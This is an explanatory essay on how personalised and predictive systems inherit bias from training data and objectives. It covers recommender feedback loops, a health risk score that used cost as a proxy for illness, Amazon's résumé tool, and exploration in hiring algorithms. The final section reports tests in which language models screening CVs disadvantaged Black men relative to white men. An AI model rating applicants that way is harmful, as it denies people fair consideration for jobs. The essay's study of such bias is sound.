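# Personalisation trained on biased historical data: the moral choices in training data and objectives

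## How personalised systems learn from records of past behaviour

Personalisation means using data about a person and similar people to choose what to show, offer or tell that person. Online shops use it to pick products, streaming services to suggest films, and social media companies to order the posts in a feed. Hospitals and employers use related methods to decide who gets extra care or an interview. Most of these systems use machine learning. Engineers give a program a large collection of past cases, called training data, and the program finds the patterns that best predict a recorded outcome.

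*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) traces the commercial use of the method to the late 1990s, when retailers began matching customers with others who had liked the same things. Researchers at that time tested such systems partly by asking users whether they found the suggestions useful and trusted them. With the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2010, much of the research effort shifted to making predictions that matched past records.

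### From records to a ranked list

There are six steps. The operator of a system collects records, chooses a target (the recorded quantity that the system will predict), fits a model, ranks the options by an objective function (the formula that fixes what counts as a good result), shows the top ones, and logs the response. An invented college makes this easier to follow. Its website has room to show each visitor one course, and its log for women so far looks like this:

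| Course | Times shown | Clicks | Completions | Clicks per showing | Completions per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 8 | 6 | 8% | 6% |
| Childcare | 900 | 90 | 36 | 10% | 4% |

The college chose to log clicks and completions and never asked visitors what they hoped to do. It sorted visitors by sex, though it could have used age or schooling, and left out people who enrol by telephone. These are decisions about whose records count and which facts about a person may affect what she sees, and real companies make them differently. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about Evolv, a firm that predicted which workers would soon quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but dropped it because residential segregation links where people live to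 their race. Other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strong such a link must be before a company should drop a useful predictor.

Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020) go further in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that collecting data about people can never be objective because every dataset about human behaviour follows some world-view. Even a reader who doubts this can accept the narrower point that the college's log would look different if other people had designed it.

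The operator next chooses a target for the program to predict. A program can learn to predict only what somebody has recorded, so the operator has to turn a loose aim ("help visitors find a suitable course") into a measurable quantity. If nobody recorded the thing that matters, the operator uses a proxy, such as cost for illness in a hospital system or clicks for preferences in a social media feed.

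In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how a team decided what its model should predict, which they observed during six months of fieldwork at a large US e-commerce company. One of the company's subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team first defined quality as whether a particular dealer would finance the buyer. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads. Because market research and trade wisdom put the important threshold at 500, the team then defined quality as a score above 500. The model did little better than chance on scores near 500, and the company halted the project. Nobody had set out to decide who deserves a loan, but if the model had worked, a buyer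 with a score of 490 would have counted as a poor lead even if some dealer was willing to lend. Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely settle such definitions with explicit moral considerations in mind.

Fitting a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions come as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. De Pasquale and colleagues describe an influential design in which the program gives every person and every item a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100. To score an item for a person, it multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds the products. With lists of only two numbers, a person at (0.9, 0.1) and a film at (0.8, 0.3) would get a score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The program derives the numbers from who reacted to what, so one person's predictions depend heavily on other people's behaviour. Engineers don't decide what the numbers stand for.

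"As close as possible" also needs a definition, and the usual one is an average:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here h is the prediction rule, xᵢ is what the records hold about person i, yᵢ is the outcome recorded for that person, and the loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction. The program picks the rule with the lowest average loss over all n people. A group with few records adds little to that average, so a rule can serve the group badly and still have a low average loss. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, reproduce a demonstration on artificial data. Minimising the average loss gave correct predictions for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. Minimising the loss of whichever group fared worst gave 83% and 82%. If the minority made up a tenth of the data, overall accuracy would drop from about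 93% to about 83%. Statistics cannot determine whether a designer ought to accept such a substantial drop.

The system then uses an objective function to rank items based on its predictions. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report on online platforms, lists maximising predicted engagement (clicks, likes, replies, viewing time) among the industry's most common approaches. It notes that companies that depend on advertising revenue have strong reasons to choose this approach.

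The social network X, for example, released new code for its main feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and updated it in May. According to X's accompanying documentation (2026), a model uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict the probability of fifteen different actions for each candidate post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get the post's score. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. The software then sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones. None of the fifteen actions is a user's answer to a question such as whether the post was worth their time.

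The weights given to clicks and completions can change which course the college shows women. If it ranks courses by clicks, women see childcare, at 10% against 8% for coding. If it ranks by completions, they see coding, at 6% against 4% for childcare. If it counts a click as 1 and a completion as w, coding scores 0.08 + 0.06w and childcare scores 0.10 + 0.04w, so coding ranks higher whenever w is greater than 1. The log doesn't contain a value for w, so the college must decide whether a completion is worth more than a click.

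Passi and Barocas discuss some US universities that predict how far a discount would sway each applicant. A university that charges $20,000 a year could give one needy student a full scholarship, or it could split the money into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four students would each pay $15,000 a year, bringing in $240,000 in total over four years. A university with a different objective, such as enrolling the most diverse class that would reach a given graduation rate, would make different offers.

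Showing only the top of the list creates a further imbalance. The college's childcare course leads by two percentage points in click rate and gets every showing. If the site divided its showings in proportion to click rates, coding would get 44% of them. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even perfectly accurate predictions would not produce a fair division of attention, because a ranking converts small differences in score into large differences in visibility. A different rule for dividing the showings might help.

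The last step is to log what the visitor did, and the log becomes training data for the next round.

### Three kinds of bias in the records

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set out an early version of the worry in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They used "bias" only for systems that discriminate against some people both systematically and unfairly, and they sorted cases by origin. Bias could exist in society before anyone built the system, come from technical constraints, or emerge when people used the system in circumstances its designers had not foreseen.

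Twenty years later, Barocas and Selbst applied the argument to machine learning and US discrimination law in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). They argued that an algorithm can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers and reproduce wider social inequalities, even without any ill intent from its programmers. In their testimony, they acknowledged that the technology might also reduce discrimination by grounding decisions more firmly in evidence and leaving less room for individual prejudice.

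In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) considered "biased data" too broad a complaint to help anyone fix a system. They divided the sources of harm into six types, three of which concern the records themselves. A later version of the framework has seven, according to *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022).

Historical bias is inequality in the world that appears even in accurate and complete records. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned women in 5% of its pictures would have matched the facts, but Google changed its results to show a higher share.

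Representation bias occurs when the records of a group are too few or too unrepresentative, which makes predictions about that group worse. About 45% of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a collection that researchers use to train image-recognition software, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Software trained on it was worse at recognising bridegrooms in photographs from Pakistan or India than in Western ones. Sampling in proportion to population does not always fix this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up only 5% of the sample, which may be too few cases to learn from.

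Measurement bias arises when a proxy measures its target less accurately, or differently, for one group than for another. If supervisors watch one group of factory workers more closely than the rest, they will record more mistakes in that group, even if everyone makes the same number.

The distinction matters when someone tries to repair a system. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector often fails on women. She collects more pictures of women, and it improves. A colleague has a program that rates job candidates and marks women down. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes, because his records are ratings by people and the program learns the same pattern from more of them. Extra data helps when the problem is in the sample, but not when it is in the measure or in the world. Even where it would help, Leavy and colleagues caution that gathering more data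 on marginalised people can mean more surveillance of them.

Measurement bias is also hard for a project's own team to detect. Passi and Barocas note that engineers usually test a model on records labelled the same way as its training data. If both sets use arrests as a measure of crime, a model that predicts arrests well will pass the test, even if arrests are a poor measure of crime.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a case where a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic, such as sex or race, although "in principle it should not". Whether it should is a moral judgement, so checking the data for accuracy cannot reveal this kind of bias. Two people could agree on every figure in the college's table and still disagree about whether it contains historical bias, because one thinks women's greater interest in childcare is a preference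 like any other and the other thinks it reflects the jobs that employers have been willing to give women.

### The feedback loop

A feedback loop exists when a system's choices shape the behaviour that becomes its next training data. *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes it as a recommender learning from users' interactions with its own output. Only recommended items receive feedback, according to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), so adding that feedback to the training data makes representation bias worse. A missing click may mean that the person was not interested, or that the system never showed her the item. De Pasquale and colleagues call this exposure bias.

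The college has made this mistake. Its click rate for coding comes from 100 showings, and a rate measured on so few people can vary a good deal by chance. This variation is usually measured by the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n the number of showings. The standard error is about 2.7 percentage points for coding and 1.0 for childcare. The two click rates differ by 2 points, but the standard error of the difference is about 2.9, so the college cannot tell from the log which course women are more likely to click. The completion figures also differ by 2 points, with a standard error of roughly 2.5, so that difference could also be due to chance.

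Now suppose the site always shows the course with the higher click rate so far. After another 9,000 women have visited, the college knows the click rate for childcare to within about 0.3 points. Its estimate for coding still rests on the original 100 showings, so the error is still 2.7 points. Unless the childcare rate falls below coding's estimated 8%, the college never finds out whether it has been showing the less popular course. Meanwhile, its log fills with women's clicks on childcare, which at a glance look like overwhelming evidence of what women like.

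The standard remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing some visitors an option that is not in the lead. If the college showed coding to one woman in ten, it would have 1,000 showings of coding after those 9,000 visits. The standard error of the difference would fall to about 0.9 points, small enough to make a real gap of 2 points fairly clear. If coding is the less popular course by that margin, the college would lose about 18 clicks, which seems a small loss. In a hospital or a job market, the people chosen for exploration may have more to lose, and someone has to decide who they are.

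Feedback loops can also compound over many rounds. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated a feedback loop with about a million real film ratings from 6,040 people, 1,709 of them women. In each of 20 rounds, a program recommended films, simulated users accepted some of them, and the accepted films joined the users' profiles before the next round. With all three recommendation methods tested, popular films became more prominent and the recorded tastes of men and women grew more alike. Women's profiles moved significantly further from their starting point than men's did, towards a population average that mostly reflected men's tastes, because men had supplied about three quarters of the ratings.

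The simulation is good evidence about what happens to a log, but weaker evidence about people. Its simulated users accepted films based on their position in the list, regardless of whether they would have enjoyed them, so some drift towards the recommendations was inevitable. Mansoury and colleagues say they measured a change in how the system represented tastes, not in the tastes themselves. Real tastes may also change as people come to like what they keep seeing, but a simulation of this design cannot detect that.

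### A thesis in two parts

The thesis to be tested is that personalised systems trained on such records inherit two different things from them.

One is inequality. The college's site had shown women childcare courses nine times as often as coding courses before anyone trained a model on the log. The cause might be an older rule, the habits of admissions staff, or the work that women in the area have usually done. Whatever the cause, a system that learns from the log starts from this inequality and may prolong it.

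The other is a set of assumptions about what people want or need. Anyone who ranks items by clicks assumes that people want what they click on, and anyone who ranks by completions assumes that they want what they finish. The college made one of these assumptions when it chose its target, probably without discussing it.

A personalised system can pass on inequality without resting on a mistaken assumption about what people want, and vice versa. Designers could mistake idle clicks for wishes even in records from a perfectly equal society, and records from a very unequal one could capture quite accurately what people there want. The two problems also call for different evidence. To show that a system passes on inequality, researchers would compare people who have the same need or ability but belong to different groups, and see whether the system treats them differently. To show that it rests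 on a mistaken assumption about wants, they would ask people what they wanted, or follow what became of them, and check the results against what the clicks had suggested.

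## Health-care risk scores that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complicated illnesses. These programmes provide extra primary care appointments and specially trained nurses to coordinate treatment. They are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients who should benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product of this type. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

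Outsiders who test commercial software can usually see only its outputs. But Obermeyer and colleagues, working with a large academic hospital, obtained the product's scores, its input data and the outcome it was built to predict, along with the patients' medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care there between 2013 and 2015. All were insured, 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare, the federal scheme mainly for people over 65.

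### How a score led to extra care

The software calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, which listed age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital sent the patient's doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

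Ideally, a hospital would rank patients by how much a place in a care programme would improve their health. That is hard to learn from records, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without a place. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Hopkins Bloomberg Public Health's *Rooting Out AI's Biases* lists several ways to measure need, including the number of diagnosed conditions, their severity and the years of life a patient stands to lose. The developers measured it by how much the patient's care would cost in the coming year.

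They had ordinary reasons for this. Sicker people generally cost more, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost sums up a person's needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. The rest of the industry also used cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

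### The same score for sicker patients

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs showed that, at a given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier medical studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

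Black patients in the sample had slightly higher average scores than White patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) and cost more per year ($8,442 against $7,540), so comparing these averages alone would have missed the bias. But Black patients were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. They cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions.

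Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes. Poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, even with insurance, and Black patients are more likely to be poor. Some doctors treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients have good reason to distrust doctors. In one trial in Oakland, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. The type of spending also differed, with Black patients having lower costs from specialists and planned surgery and higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis.

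Suppose, using invented figures, that hospitals spend $2,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would each cost $8,000 a year. Software that predicted cost perfectly would give them the same score, so more accurate cost predictions wouldn't solve the problem.

The real software behaved in much this way. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If R is the score, C is cost and H is health, the two tests look like this:

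average C given R: about the same for Black and White patients

average H given R: worse for Black patients

The software passes the first test and fails the second. This is measurement bias, with cost as the faulty proxy.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the size of the disparity. They replaced White patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

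The second figure has become the study's best-known result, but it does not predict what a better model would achieve. The swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year the software was meant to predict, data that no model would have in advance. Every swap also replaced a White patient with a Black one.

### What happened with a different target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, and how many of those patients were Black.

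| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The model also identified fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money. However, Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes don't reduce every kind of spending. They work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care. Total cost was therefore a poor target even for saving money. The model trained on avoidable cost selected patients who accounted for more of the avoidable spending,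 and it selected about 50% more Black patients than the model trained on total cost.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and agreed, at least in private, that there was a problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the model's target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the rest of the model. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

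The national data weaken the objection that the study covered only one product at one hospital, but they don't cover people without insurance, whose access to care is presumably worse. The 84% figure also slightly overstates the improvement. The new target included health and the test counted chronic conditions, so some improvement on that test was to be expected.

The company was more defensive in public. The study had not named the product, but press reports identified it as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That was true and consistent with the researchers' findings, but it raises the question of who is responsible when a hospital uses a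 cost score to judge need.

Optum made a stronger argument in a 2019 news story archived by the AI Incident Database. It called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were meant to use the cost model alongside other information, above all the doctor's expertise. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily have arisen by chance. If it had chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%. Doctors' involvement therefore did little to correct the scores, though they were not solely responsible, because administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

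New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day after the study appeared online. They called the results "unlawful in New York", whether intended or not, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Another vendor, the actuarial firm Milliman, checked its own products. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, reported no racial bias, by the firm's own definition, in two diagnosis-based Medicare models.

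It is unclear whether Optum's revised model ever reached patients. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they hoped to include the improvements in a future version. In the Commonwealth Fund's April 2023 interview *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer said that many of the algorithms used for this purpose still had the bias. Runquist wrote in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Runquist urges hospital leaders to audit tools before buying them and to require transparency in their contracts with vendors.

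### Why extra predictors can make decisions worse

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved that giving a model more facts about each person can make its predictions of the true outcome less accurate when it is trained on a biased proxy for that outcome. Developers often include every fact they have, expecting the useless ones to have no effect.

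They explain the idea with arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crime. In their example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so this resident has probably committed fewer. If where people live has little effect on whether they commit crimes, this resident is also less likely to offend in future. But the heavier policing makes another arrest more likely, so a model that predicts arrests will rate this resident as the higher risk if it has the address, whereas it would rate the two people equally without it.

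The same thing can happen with medical costs. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same diagnoses on record, but one lives near a clinic and the other lives far away. The distant patients see doctors less often, so those who still have the same diagnoses tend to be somewhat sicker.

| | Near the clinic | Far from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the care they need | $6,000 | $7,000 |
| Cost of the care they get | $6,000 | $4,000 |
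| Prediction from diagnoses alone | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Prediction from diagnoses and distance | $6,000 | $4,000 |

Adding distance makes the model's predictions of cost perfect but its predictions of need worse. Without distance, the model underestimates need by $1,000 for one group and $2,000 for the other, an average squared error of 2.5 million. Adding distance changes those errors to zero and $3,000, which raises the average squared error to 4.5 million. The model also then ranks the healthier group first.

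The theorem gives the general rule:

change in squared error on the true outcome = G − 2C

G is the amount by which the extra fact reduces the squared error on the proxy. C is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true outcome among people whose other recorded data are the same. Covariance is positive when two quantities rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. In the example, G is 1 million and C is −0.5 million, so the error on the true outcome grows by 2 million. G is never negative, so an extra fact that changes the predictions always increases this error if C is zero or negative. It reduces the error only if C is more than half of G. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, extra facts generally reduce the error, as developers expect.

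Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on artificial data that Obermeyer's team had released in place of the real hospital records to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one using all 150 available predictors and the other using 128 that described current health. The smaller model left out past spending and demographic facts such as age, sex and race. However many patients the programme enrolled, the smaller model found more of those who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year, and it selected more Black patients.

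This suggests that a hospital with only cost data to train on could improve its risk scores simply by dropping some predictors. But the larger model used race, which the commercial software did not, so the experiment doesn't show how much that software would have gained from dropping predictors. Choosing which ones to drop is also difficult, because a developer needs some idea of how each predictor relates to the true outcome, which the records usually lack. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring that outcome for a small sample of people, even if the sample is too small to train a model.

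### Detecting a biased target

As Passi and Barocas noted, testing a model against its own target will not reveal a faulty proxy. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) argue in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* that attempts to make a model fairer on a biased proxy can make it less fair on the outcome that matters. For example, one common suggestion is to fit a separate model for each group. With the earlier figures of $2,000 and $1,600 per condition, and groups of equal size, a shared model that saw only the number of conditions would predict about $9,000 for anyone with five. A separate model for Black patients would predict $8,000, which is more accurate about cost but would move them down the list.

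Checking against a second measure can expose the bias, but Mhasawade and colleagues show that this works reliably only if the second measure is unbiased. Obermeyer and colleagues relied mostly on counts of chronic conditions, which include a condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients were less likely to get a diagnosis, the count understated their illness, and the real disparity was larger than the study reported. Laboratory results are a useful cross-check because they don't depend on a doctor's opinion, but a patient still has to come in for the test.

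Even a perfect measure of illness would not test the hospital's original assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. Some very sick patients may gain little from extra appointments, and the study did not compare how much different patients benefited.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a newer tool for looking for biased targets in a small sample of records. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it. Reconstruction improves as the network trains on more records, and AEquity uses the shape of that improvement to estimate how many records the network needs to learn what a group looks like. It does this separately for the Black and White patients whom a given target marks as high-risk. A large difference between the two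 estimates suggests that the target is picking out different kinds of patients in each group.

Gulamali and colleagues tried this with the three targets from the Obermeyer study, using 1,024 records, half from Black patients and half from White patients. For total cost, the groups differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 39% more records than the other. The difference was also significant for avoidable cost. For chronic conditions, it was not significant among high-risk patients, although some difference remained among low-risk patients. AEquity therefore identified the target that the earlier study had favoured, using about 3% of the available data.

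That is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the answer in this case. AEquity also measures how hard a group's records are to learn, not how ill its members are, so two groups whose records are equally easy to learn could still need different amounts of care. The tool can compare only targets that have already been recorded. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that if those are all distorted, experts will have to create new ones, which is slow and expensive.

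They also applied AEquity to a large national health survey where nobody had reported such a bias. The difference between Black and White participants was 1.00 for deaths within one year and 0.60 for deaths within five, so they chose five-year mortality as the less biased target. But these are different medical questions, and a hospital that wants to find people in danger this year cannot switch to five-year mortality just because the two groups look more alike on it.

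## Hiring tools trained on past hiring decisions

Nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so an employer can't check its hiring decisions the way a hospital can check a risk score against blood tests. Developers of hiring software therefore tend to train it on employers' old CVs and records of which applicants were selected.

### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon started building such software in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the project based on the accounts of five people familiar with it. The software gave each candidate one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The CVs covered ten years, and most came from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon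 abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018).

By 2015 the team could see that the software treated men and women differently for software development and other technical jobs. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". It gave little weight to programming skills, because nearly every applicant listed them.

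Dastin's story does not specify what the models had to predict, and the explanation for the bias depends on it. A shortage of women in the data doesn't by itself teach a model to mark women down. Suppose 800 men and 200 women had applied, and Amazon had hired one in ten of each. In a model that predicted hiring, the word "women's" would make no difference. The model would learn to penalise the word if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate. It could also learn to do so if the engineers had built it to score how closely a CV resembled those of the people hired, since 80 of those 100 people would be men. Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union favours this second explanation, arguing in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a tool that looks for CVs like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

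Amazon edited the models so that "women's" and similar terms had no effect, but Dastin's sources said the software could still discriminate in other ways. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* gives this risk as the reason Amazon dropped the project by early 2017. But the tool also returned results almost at random, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), so it is hard to know whether Amazon would have dropped a biased tool that picked good engineers. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

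### Why removing a characteristic fails

The Amazon team had deleted some terms that revealed an applicant's sex, but many others remained, and several weak clues can together strongly indicate a person's sex.

Suppose a fifth of applicants are women and the software has no field for sex. A CV mentions a college, a sport and a volunteer job, each of which is twice as common on women's CVs as on men's. Before the software reads the CV, the odds that the applicant is a woman are 1 to 4. If the three details occur independently within each sex, each one doubles the odds, bringing them to 8 to 4. The probability rises from 20% to 67%, whereas any one of the details alone would have raised it only to 33%.

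The model never has to work out anyone's sex for this to matter. Say that past recruiters rated applicants on skill but took d points off for being a woman:

past rating = skill − d × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man)

A model that predicts those ratings as accurately as possible without knowing sex will produce:

prediction = expected skill − d × P(woman | CV)

The last term is the probability that someone with this CV is a woman. If d is 10 points, the applicant with the three details loses 6.7 points. Suppose the employer notices that the college is a proxy for sex and deletes it. Two details remain, the odds fall to 4 to 4, and the applicant still loses 5 points. A man with the same college, sport and volunteer job would lose just as much as she would. A woman whose CV read like a typical male engineer's would lose very little.

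Deleting every detail linked to sex would remove the penalty but would probably also ruin the tool. Most details of a person's working life are somewhat more common among one sex than the other, and many are also evidence of skill. The word "executed" may reflect how men like to write about themselves or the projects that managers gave them. The designer has to decide which, and can't tell from the old ratings because they mix the two together.

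Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a cleverer remedy in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). The developer includes the protected characteristic when fitting the model, then gives every applicant the same value for it when scoring. In the example, the model would assign the 10-point penalty to sex itself instead of spreading it over colleges and sports. Scoring everyone as if they were men would then leave only the estimate of skill. This works if recruiters penalised women for being women, but not if they undervalued things that women tended to do, such as part-time work, because the penalty would stay attached to those things. It also requires the employer to know each past applicant's sex, which it would not collect under a policy of blindness.

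Withholding group membership from a model can create a different problem when the same fact means different things in different groups. In an old dataset, a two-year employment gap might be a mildly bad sign among men but uninformative among women, many of whom had been caring for small children. A model that isn't given applicants' sex has to treat the gap the same way for everyone.

### Giving credit for what an employer might learn

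An employer could also change the objective. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) argue that ordinary hiring algorithms only exploit what a firm already knows, by selecting from groups with proven track records. They built an algorithm that also gave some credit for exploration, meaning what the firm would learn by interviewing a person unlike those it had interviewed before.

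Their data came from recruitment for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company, which turned down about 95% of applicants on the strength of their CVs. Even among those who got an interview, only 10% received an offer, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Li teaches. The researchers built three algorithms to choose whom to interview. One learned from past applicants and then stayed fixed. The next used the same method but added the results of new interviews as it went along. The third also updated itself, and added an exploration bonus to each applicant's score:

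score = predicted chance of being hired + k × uncertainty of that prediction

Here k sets how much the firm is willing to pay for information. Engineers call this an upper confidence bound, because it ranks people by how good they might plausibly turn out to be. An invented firm that measures uncertainty by the standard error, with k equal to 1, would score two kinds of applicant like this:

| Background | Interviewed so far | Hired | Hiring rate | Standard error | Score |
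|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 1.0 points | 13.0 |
| Rare | 25 | 2 | 8% | 5.4 points | 13.4 |

An algorithm that looked only at the hiring rate would stay with familiar backgrounds, as the invented college's website stayed with childcare. With the bonus, the next interview goes to someone with a rare background. If the firm interviews 75 more such people and hires six, the rate is still 8% but the standard error falls to 2.7, so their score drops to 10.7 and the familiar applicants move ahead. The firm would have made about three fewer hires because of the experiment. If it hires 12 of the 75 instead, the score rises to 17.5, and the firm has found good people it would have ignored based on its records.

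This is more selective than the invented college's plan of showing coding to one woman in ten, because the bonus favours the cases the firm knows least about and shrinks as the firm learns. Li and colleagues used a more elaborate measure of uncertainty, based on an applicant's whole profile. As the trade publication HR Dive explains, an unusual degree subject, home region or work history could all earn a bonus, and bonuses tended to be higher for groups the firm had seldom interviewed.

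All three algorithms chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the firm's own staff had picked. Black and Hispanic applicants made up about a tenth of the people the firm had interviewed. The two algorithms without a bonus would have cut that share to 5% or less, while the one with a bonus would have raised it to nearly a quarter. The firm could therefore have improved on its recruiters' choices without giving up diversity, but this depended on which objective the designers chose.

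These figures are estimates, because the firm never used the algorithms to choose applicants, and nobody knows whether an applicant who got no interview would have been hired. Li and colleagues dealt with this partly by giving more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those an algorithm would have picked. They also made use of the fact that the firm had assigned CVs to screeners more or less at random. Some screeners were more lenient than others, so the researchers could see what became of borderline applicants who happened to get a lenient one. Both methods are reasonable, but they depend on assumptions that a live trial would not need.

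In the main results, "quality" also means that the firm hired the person. Exploration supplies missing records, but it can't correct interviewers who undervalue some groups. The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that an employer can compound an earlier injustice even by relying on an accurate record.

### Language models as screeners

An employer can now automate screening without ten years of its own CVs by giving a general-purpose language model a job description and asking it to rate the applicants. The model has learned from vast amounts of other people's writing, so nobody can identify the hiring decisions behind its ratings. Researchers test such models by changing only the signs of race and sex on otherwise identical CVs.

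An early test at the University of Washington found that, in some settings, the models disadvantaged Black men compared with white men in up to 100% of cases. Kyra Wilson, who led the test, warned in an interview with Fortune (2025) of a feedback loop in which companies train biased models on more and more biased data.
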